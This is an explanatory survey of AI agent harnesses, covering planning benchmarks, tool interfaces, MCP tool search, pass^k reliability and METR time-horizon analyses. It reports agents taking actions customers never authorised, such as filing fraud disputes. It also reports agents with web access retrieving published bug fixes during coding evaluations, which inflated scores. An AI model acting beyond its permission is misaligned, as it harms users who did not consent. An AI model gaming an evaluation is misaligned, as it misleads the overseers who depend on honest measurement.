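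In a common form of this training, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so developers don't have to specify a planning procedure. Traces in which the model divides the problem, tests ideas and backtracks when an approach fails tend to reach the right answer more often, so training reinforces those habits. A single call to a reasoning model can therefore include the proposals, checks and corrections that earlier harnesses spread over many calls.

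Formal tools can also supply the training signal. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains models with feedback from a symbolic solver, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains them to correct failed branches of a search. In both cases, some of the checking happens before the model is released instead of during each task.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning matters when the harness stays the same. In its benchmark, agents must use tools to look up facts and plan either a trip of several days, down to the minute, or a shopping cart with the right products and coupons at the lowest price. GPT-5.2 produced fully correct plans for 4.5% of tasks with reasoning switched off and 44.6% with reasoning set to high. Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, from 26.3% to 33.9%. Its travel score rose from 6.7% to 22.7%, while its shopping score hardly changed.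 The benefit of reasoning evidently depends on both the model and the task.

### Results on formal planning tasks

Tests in 2023 and 2024 gave good reason to doubt that language models could plan. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. In later tests on PlanBench, a set of classical planning problems in ordinary language, Claude 3 Opus had the best result on Blocksworld, at 59.3%. No model exceeded 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with the names changed. Since changing the names makes no difference to a classical planner, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly retrieving plans similar to ones in their training data. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on every token, however hard the problem, cannot be reasoning in a principled way.

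These results no longer hold for some recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Adding a pipeline that writes PDDL and calls a planner changed its average by only 0.1 percentage points. The pipeline helped other models more. It raised GPT-5 mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the pipeline, and with it solved every task in three of the four datasets.

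PlanBench is now too easy to separate the best models, since its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models and classical planners on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks each solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

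| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the names were meaningful, and nearly as many as the best of them when the names were random. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the domains, such as Blocksworld, despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it there. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so retrieving familiar examples cannot explain most of its success. The models also avoid the limit on computation per token by writing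 more tokens for harder problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces when the names were random.

The overall total hides large differences between domains. In Childsnack, where the same pattern of actions repeats, Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cautions that counts of solved tasks can obscure plan quality. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners use far less energy and still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan.

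A model that can write a valid plan can also fail when it acts step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave older models, including GPT-4o, tasks with hidden PDDL rules. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. The environment did not cause the drop, because an agent could always have written the full plan first and carried it out within its budget. Across all the models, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The systems also recognised only 8.9% of the impossible tasks. Current agents may do much better, because the researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training and one impossible action ended the attempt.

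### M-Plan: planning with retrieved experience

An agent often plans better when it can recall how similar tasks went, which makes the contributions of planning and memory hard to separate. *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that retrieves two past successes and one past failure at the start of a task. A planner uses the successes to write milestones for the new task, and an "insighter" adds warnings and useful details. An "actioner" then chooses the actions. If the actioner makes an invalid move, a "hinter" compares its progress with the milestones and suggests a correction. When the task ends, an optimizer cleans up the record and stores it for later use.

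The researchers removed one part at a time on interactive PDDL tasks with Qwen3-32B, averaging three runs.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full M-Plan | 52.8 |
| Without the optimizer | 47.8 |
| Without the insighter | 48.3 |
| Without retrieved past cases | 42.5 |
| Without the hinter | 41.1 |

Removing retrieval while keeping the planner lowered success by 10.3 percentage points. One could attribute this loss to memory, because the harness no longer supplied past cases, or to planning, because the planner had less information. The actioner also receives the retrieved cases as examples, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the milestones. Separating these effects would require comparing runs that send the cases to the planner alone, to the actioner alone and to both. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

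Removing the hinter lowered performance by 11.7 points, about as much as removing retrieval did, which suggests that revision matters as much as the original plan. Both results come from a fairly small model, and a stronger one might recover from invalid moves without a separate hinter.

### Are separate planning modules redundant?

The argument that added planning components are redundant rests on improvements in the models. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from a formal planner on PlanBench. In METR's comparison of harnesses, Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code, which has task lists and subagents. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 likewise did no better in Codex than in Triframe, but this is weaker evidence for simple harnesses because Triframe itself searches over actions. METR's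 preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct.

The opposing case is strongest for tasks with strict constraints, where one error invalidates the whole plan. On *DeepPlanning*'s travel tasks, GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of the eight groups of common-sense checks and met all the user's own requirements in 83.3% of tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. If failures were independent and equally likely in each group, about 31% of plans would be fully correct ($0.885^8 \times 0.833$). The error rates on single constraints are thus enough to explain most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents missed tool calls, overlooked constraints that the user hadn't stated, and often failed to check the whole plan or backtrack.

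Newer models make fewer such errors. On a later leaderboard from Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.5% on travel. But a better harness can produce a similar improvement. In *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote the prompts, tools and workflow of an agent running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The agent's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 64.4% on travel and from 50.8% to 66.7% on shopping. The same method left a Mistral model at 1.6% on travel, so a better harness seems to help only if the model is already fairly capable. The rewrites changed several things at once, so the gains can't be attributed to planning alone.

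External checks matter most when an agent can't undo its actions, such as cancelling a reservation or paying a refund. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for such cases. The researchers first turned each company's written policy into logical rules, with a language model's help and several hours of manual checking. One airline rule is that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that none of its flights has been flown. For each request, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. A verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the rules. The model can try up to eight times to repair a faulty plan. During execution, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent then checks the plan for another way to proceed.

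Without these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 88% and broke no rules. The lack of violations follows from the design, because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules the researchers use to count violations. The higher completion rate is more informative. However, the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have left more mistakes for the harness to fix, and the researchers corrected some rules while auditing the results.

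The monitor accounts for much of the improvement. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% without a violation when it had an unverified plan, 46% with a verified plan and 50% when it could also reuse verified sub-plans. Adding the monitor raised this to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. But part of the monitor's effect may come from the plan, which shows the agent what to do after a blocked call. Two other rule-based monitors without such a plan did worse, though they also let some violations through.

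Asking a model to check itself is a poor substitute for using a program that knows the rules, because the program has information the model lacks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic that was a second call to the same model, with the same history and no tools. With the critic, 66% of attempts ended in an impossible action, compared with 67% without it, and the critic's objections used up the budget in 15% of attempts.

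These findings suggest that instructions to plan help less as models improve, while independent checks remain useful. But checking with Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On a set of file and document tasks, it raised the share that Opus completed without a violation from 11.6% to 18.6%, but lowered the total share completed from 30.2% to 18.6%. Accepting these drawbacks to avoid violations makes sense when an agent issues refunds, but is questionable when it drafts a document that someone will review anyway.

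## Tool use

An agent carries out its plan by calling tools, which are programs that the harness runs at the model's request, such as a command line, a web search or an airline's booking system. Tool use had by far the largest Shapley value of the five components in Liu's experiment. This is unsurprising, since an agent without tools can only write text. A call can fail because of the model, the interface that presents the tool to the model, or the outside service that carries out the request.

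### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday." The harness puts a description of each tool into the model's context. The description of the update_event tool contains its name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema that lists its arguments (an event ID and a new start time) and their types. If the description doesn't mention that the calendar uses Greenwich time, the assistant may move a New York user's appointment to the wrong hour without getting an error message.

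The model then chooses a tool. It needs search_events first because the user didn't give the event's ID. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines the findings of 27 benchmark and audit papers. One of these, ToolScan, distinguishes seven types of error, three of which concern the choice of call: naming a tool that doesn't exist, making too few calls, and repeating a call for no reason. A model can also pick a real but unsuitable tool, such as create_event in this case, which would leave the user with two appointments.

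Next, the model fills in the arguments. ToolScan lists wrong values, wrong argument names and wrong types as errors at this step. NoisyToolBench, another of the 27 papers, found that when a request leaves out a value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. The user didn't say what time on Friday, so the assistant might write 10:00.

Before running the call, the harness checks it. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes this stage as

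$$\hat a_t \leftarrow \text{Validate}(\mathcal V, \tilde a_t),$$

where $\tilde a_t$ is the call the model proposes, $\mathcal V$ the set of checks, and $\hat a_t$ the call the harness will execute. Validation catches ToolScan's remaining type of error, output in the wrong format, as well as unknown tools and missing arguments. It doesn't catch the invented 10:00, which is a perfectly valid time. Xu recommends stronger checks, or a person's approval, for actions with serious effects, such as payments.

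The harness then sends the call to the calendar service. The call may fail because the login has expired or the event no longer exists. A timeout is harder to deal with, because the service may or may not have made the change before the connection broke. The harness can safely repeat a search after a timeout, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

Finally, the harness adds the service's reply to the context, and the model has to interpret it. If the dentist has not yet confirmed the new time, the assistant should not tell the user that the appointment has moved. Long replies are a particular problem. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real applications. Roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong tool output. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though the tasks were often simple in principle,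 such as comparing prices.

Some of these errors do much more damage than others. All the models Li and colleagues tested caused errors during execution, for example by requesting something that didn't exist, but how often they did so had no significant correlation with success. The error message often contains what the model needs to correct the call. Invented tool names were more likely to lower the score, though leading models rarely produced them. An invented appointment time is probably worse than either, because nothing in the run flags it.

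Albayaydh and colleagues report that strong models consistently choose the right function on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard when one call is enough. The models do much worse when they have to track a changing state over several turns or recognise that no tool is appropriate. Much of this evidence comes from older models, so current error rates are probably lower.

### The case for a special interface

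*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a better interface could help the models of the time. It argued that software designed for people suits language models badly. A model processes every token of irrelevant output that a person could skim past. A standard shell also lacks a simple command for editing a few lines of a file, and it doesn't warn when an edit breaks the code.

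SWE-agent's interface follows four principles: actions should be simple, each action should accomplish a lot, feedback should be informative but short, and guardrails should catch mistakes early. A search returns at most 50 results, and if there are more, the harness prompts the model for a narrower query. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If a syntax checker finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and prompts the model to try again.

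With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, while an agent with an ordinary shell solved 11.0%. Both had a worked example in the prompt. Without it, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%, so the advantage of SWE-agent's interface didn't depend on the example.

A badly designed tool could be worse than none. The model solved 12.0% of the tasks with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as text editors do for people, and 15.7% with no special search tool. It tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. Other design choices also affected the results. The model solved fewer tasks when the file viewer showed whole files instead of 100 lines (12.7%) and when the edit command was removed (10.3%).

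The absolute scores are probably too high. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an audit that corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests, which lowered SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench from about 12.5% to about 4%. Correcting both agents' scores in a similar way might also narrow the gap between them.

### A command line or typed tools?

Newer models need less of this help. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that SWE-bench tested early-2026 models in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash.

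*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. One version of the harness had bash and seven typed tools, whose arguments each have a fixed name and type. These tools were mostly for reading, editing and searching files. The other version had only bash for these jobs. The agents attempted SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

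| Model | SWE-bench Verified, typed tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, typed tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2 ($0.09) | 10.2 ($0.03) | 13.5 ($0.14) | 3.4 ($0.02) |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0 ($0.34) | 42.4 ($0.35) | 28.1 ($0.28) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8 ($2.33) | 69.4 ($1.11) | 44.9 ($2.43) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6 ($3.14) | 45.4 ($1.72) | 37.1 ($2.22) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

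The largest Nemotron model did at least as well with bash alone as with more tools, and it cost less than half as much to run on SWE-bench Verified and 30% less on Terminal-Bench. It made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified, apparently because it combined several operations in one shell command. The smallest model kept calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run length fell from 71 turns to 15.

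Mistral's results suggest that even a capable model may need typed tools. It scored highest of the four models on SWE-bench Verified when it had them, but its score fell 23 points without them. About a third of its bash-only runs on that benchmark ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with typed tools. On Terminal-Bench, where it used bash for 72% of its actions even when it had typed tools, it did better with bash alone. Skill with a particular interface, which presumably depends on training, seems to matter more than general ability.

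With bash, the largest Nemotron solved only five more Terminal-Bench tasks and Mistral only six more, and neither gain is statistically significant. The typed tools also came with extras, such as an automatic check for errors after each edit to a Python file, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole interface. File tools raised the scores of both models in NanoHarness, so bash alone isn't always better, even for strong models.

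Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three complete harnesses by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure chance variation. No harness was consistently best. On the larger of two task sets, Claude Code, which has typed file tools, and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

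The gaps between harnesses were larger for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because it didn't continue replies that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The three harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how they handle long histories, so the near-tie between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But that effect must be small for most current models on this benchmark, unless another difference cancels it.

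### Large tool collections

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to applications. For example, the developer of a calendar can write one MCP server that describes the calendar's tools and runs calls to them. Any compatible harness can then use that server.

MCP makes it easy to give an agent more tools than it can handle well. Toolathlon, the benchmark in *The Tool Decathlon*, covers 32 applications with 604 tools. If each description takes 200 tokens, the full set would occupy about 121,000 tokens before the agent has done any work. Li and colleagues load only the applications a task needs, but this still leaves an average of 70 tools, which would take about 14,000 tokens. Harnesses send the tool definitions with every step, as Liu and Han point out, so an agent that takes 20 steps would process those 14,000 tokens 20 times.

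A larger tool set contains more tools that resemble each other. An agent connected to email, a calendar and a note-taking app might be able to create a reminder in all three and choose the one its user never checks. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, failure rates generally rise with the size and diversity of the tool set.

#### Searching for tools

A harness can keep most tool descriptions out of the context and give the model a search tool instead. To refund a customer, the model searches for "refund order", the harness loads the descriptions of the five best matches, and the model calls one of them. At 200 tokens each, the five descriptions take up 1,000 tokens instead of 121,000. The search adds a step, and the agent fails if the search misses the right tool or the model doesn't search for it.

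Models sometimes don't search when they could. Fan and colleagues gave some versions of their harness a tool for retrieving old outputs that the harness had removed from the context. In 36 of 64 settings the model never called the tool, and the tool brought no consistent gain in accuracy. An agent is less likely to ignore tool search, because it can't act without a tool, but it may stop at the first tool that seems to work.

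The banking tasks in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* partly test this ability, because the agent often has to use tools that only the bank's documentation mentions. The agent serves a simulated customer and can search 698 internal documents for rules and procedures. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, solved about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra supplied exactly the documents each task required, the result rose only to about 40%. Perfect search would therefore have prevented about a fifth of the failures.

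Newer models search more efficiently. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and solved 12 percentage points more of the tasks. GPT-5.5 also searched again when the conversation changed, such as when a customer grew frustrated and the agent needed the rules for transferring the call. The weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on those results.

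#### Calling tools from code

Another remedy is to let the model write a program that calls several tools. Suppose an agent has to find which of 50 employees exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary calls, all 50 expense reports enter its context. If the harness offers the tools as functions, the model can write a program that fetches the reports, adds up the amounts and prints only the names of those over budget. This can save dozens of model calls, and the program does the arithmetic exactly. But the model doesn't see the reports, so it may not notice that some amounts are in a different currency. A bug can also affect all 50 records at once, and a person can't easily approve each action.

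Shell commands that combine several operations work similarly, so the largest Nemotron model's savings are indirect evidence for this approach. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which coding agents could only use a tool for executing code. Success rates stayed about the same, while the effect on cost varied with the agent and the kind of task. In Sierra's banking tests, models did better when they could explore the documents with terminal commands than when they could only search by meaning, but they responded more slowly. Code seems to help most when the model programs well and the task involves filtering a lot of material.

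### Benchmarks and pass^k

Sierra's τ-bench benchmarks simulate customer service. A second language model plays the customer, while the agent uses tools and follows company policy. According to Steel.dev, which tracks published results, a task counts as solved if the database ends in the correct state. Frontier models now regularly solve more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt.

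A company also needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the probability that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability $p = 0.9$, its pass^k for $k = 8$, the probability that all eight attempts succeed, is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^k$, which is almost 100% for the same agent at $k = 8$. Pass@k is useful when a checker can pick out the correct attempt, as with a mathematical proof. Pass^k is more relevant to refunds, where every attempt affects a real customer.

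The 43% figure holds only if the agent finds every task equally hard. Pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$ over the benchmark's tasks, where $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% rather than 43%. Real agents fall between these cases, as the table shows.

| Model and benchmark | First attempt (%) | $k$ | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard (%) | Measured pass^k (%) |
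|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Toolathlon | 38.6 | 3 | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5, Toolathlon | 30.6 | 3 | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-Banking | 25.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-Banking | 37.4 | 4 | 2.0 | 20.6 |

The measured values are far higher than they would be if all tasks were equally difficult, so each model solves some tasks reliably and nearly always fails others. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, pass^4 more than doubled, while success on the first attempt rose by less than 50%. GPT-5.5 is therefore more consistent as well as more capable than GPT-5.2.

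Toolathlon has 108 tasks, most of which span several applications. In one, the agent must collect homework submissions from email, run each student's program and enter the grades in Canvas, a course website. The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 38.6%. Setting GPT-5 to reason harder didn't help (29.0%, compared with 30.6%), and Li and colleagues suggest that agents often ended a task before they had explored enough. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 56.5%. The best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, reached 51.8%, up from 20.1% for the best open model in the original test.

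Command-line benchmarks have also become harder. Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, was released because models had saturated many of the earlier tasks. The best models initially solved about 34% of version 3.0, and Snorkel AI later listed Claude Opus 5 at 42.7%. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do.

### Model, interface or outside service?

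Inventing an argument for a tool call, misreading a clear reply and doing more than the user asked are all failures of the model. Sierra found that many models completed the expected actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a replacement card. GPT-5.2 failed about 60% of the banking tasks even when it was given the right documents, so most of its failures on those tasks had little to do with search.

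Interface failures include misleading tool descriptions, search tools that return too much, and replies that the harness cuts short. Li and colleagues found that many open-source MCP servers contained bugs or lacked necessary tools, and they repaired these servers before testing on Toolathlon. Toolathlon's scores therefore leave out many interface failures that users would meet in practice.

Some interface failures look like model failures. The smallest Nemotron model invented tool names, but this did much less harm when the harness offered the tools the model tried to call. A developer could fix this by training the model on bash or by changing the interface. The developer would need to test both to find out which helps more, because the error log alone would not show this.

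Expired logins and service outages come from outside the agent, but the harness can share responsibility for the resulting failures because it can prepare for such problems. For example, OpenCode's search tools download a program on first use, so they fail without an internet connection. Liu and Han avoided this by installing the program in advance.

The benchmark can also be wrong. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task that expected the agent to refuse a change to a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed it to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. Tools can also inflate scores. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access, and in 312 of 439 attempts they retrieved the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and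 Han discarded those results and reran the tests offline.

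## Long-horizon coherence: how errors accumulate

The formula for pass^k, the chance that several attempts all succeed, also describes a single long attempt. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and it cannot repair an error. It then completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps, ten times as long for a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step. More generally, an agent with per-step accuracy $p$ completes $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with probability $s$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

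Real work differs from this model. Steps vary in difficulty, and an agent that opens the wrong file can usually open the right one next. An agent can also lose coherence without making an obvious error, for example by taking a series of sensible steps towards a goal that is no longer the user's.

### METR's time horizon

Researchers can rarely count the steps that a real task requires, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

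$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Each task must be a connected piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

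GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its ability. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length.

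METR's next update, in November, described the relevant abilities as "harder to measure" and added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

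Longer tasks will not remove all the uncertainty, because the human completion times are themselves estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that allowing for this widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased.

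Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Is the failure rate constant?

If agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, the whole curve follows from a single number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for METR's first results. The agent's success rate is

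$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, where the model predicts 19. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, any one of which can sink the attempt, and that agents are not good at recovering from mistakes.

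People did better on long tasks than this curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Better recovery from mistakes could explain the difference, as could a mix of abilities, since the more able people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

Later analysis suggested that agents don't follow the curve either. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new fit by Gus Hamilton, who used the Weibull distribution, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ determines how the hazard, the momentary rate of failure, changes over time. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls if $k$ is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and clustered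 around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The table shows what the new fit implies for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

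METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its estimate of the 99% horizon is about 20 times longer. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below 99%.

Differences between tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind by themselves, so the curve doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 9%). The chance of getting through the second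 hour appears to be 75%, compared with 60% for the first, even though the hazard within each task never changes.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds, which is 45% in the example. If the hazard falls during a task, the two-hour attempt succeeds more often than that, and if the hazard rises, it succeeds less often.

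Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. The evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the first data release. Results from the second release were less consistent, and no frontier model showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder per hour, the hazard will seem to rise even if agents stay equally reliable throughout. Ord's original model therefore remains a reasonable first approximation near the 50% horizon, but where it fits or fails is weak evidence about what happens inside a task.

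### Repairing errors and repeating them

Correcting errors should make long tasks much easier. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps cause failure. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 steps to 693. Experiments that control the steps can show this more directly.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In the $p^n$ model this doesn't matter, because the first error ends the attempt. But an agent that repairs an error and carries on usually still has the error in its context.

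Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect, which they call self-conditioning, with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (37) and "river" (−12), the correct answers are 37 and 25.

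All but the smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the small ones could already do each step. Combining several outputs from a smaller model did not give the same benefit.

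The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, an effect called context rot. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which is self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still less accurate after a faulty one.

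Training models to reason before answering eliminated self-conditioning in these experiments. Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning or check their answers was not enough. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the way it began, and the models' earlier reasoning is not kept in the context, so they treat each turn as a new problem. The second explanation fits their finding that removing old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models.

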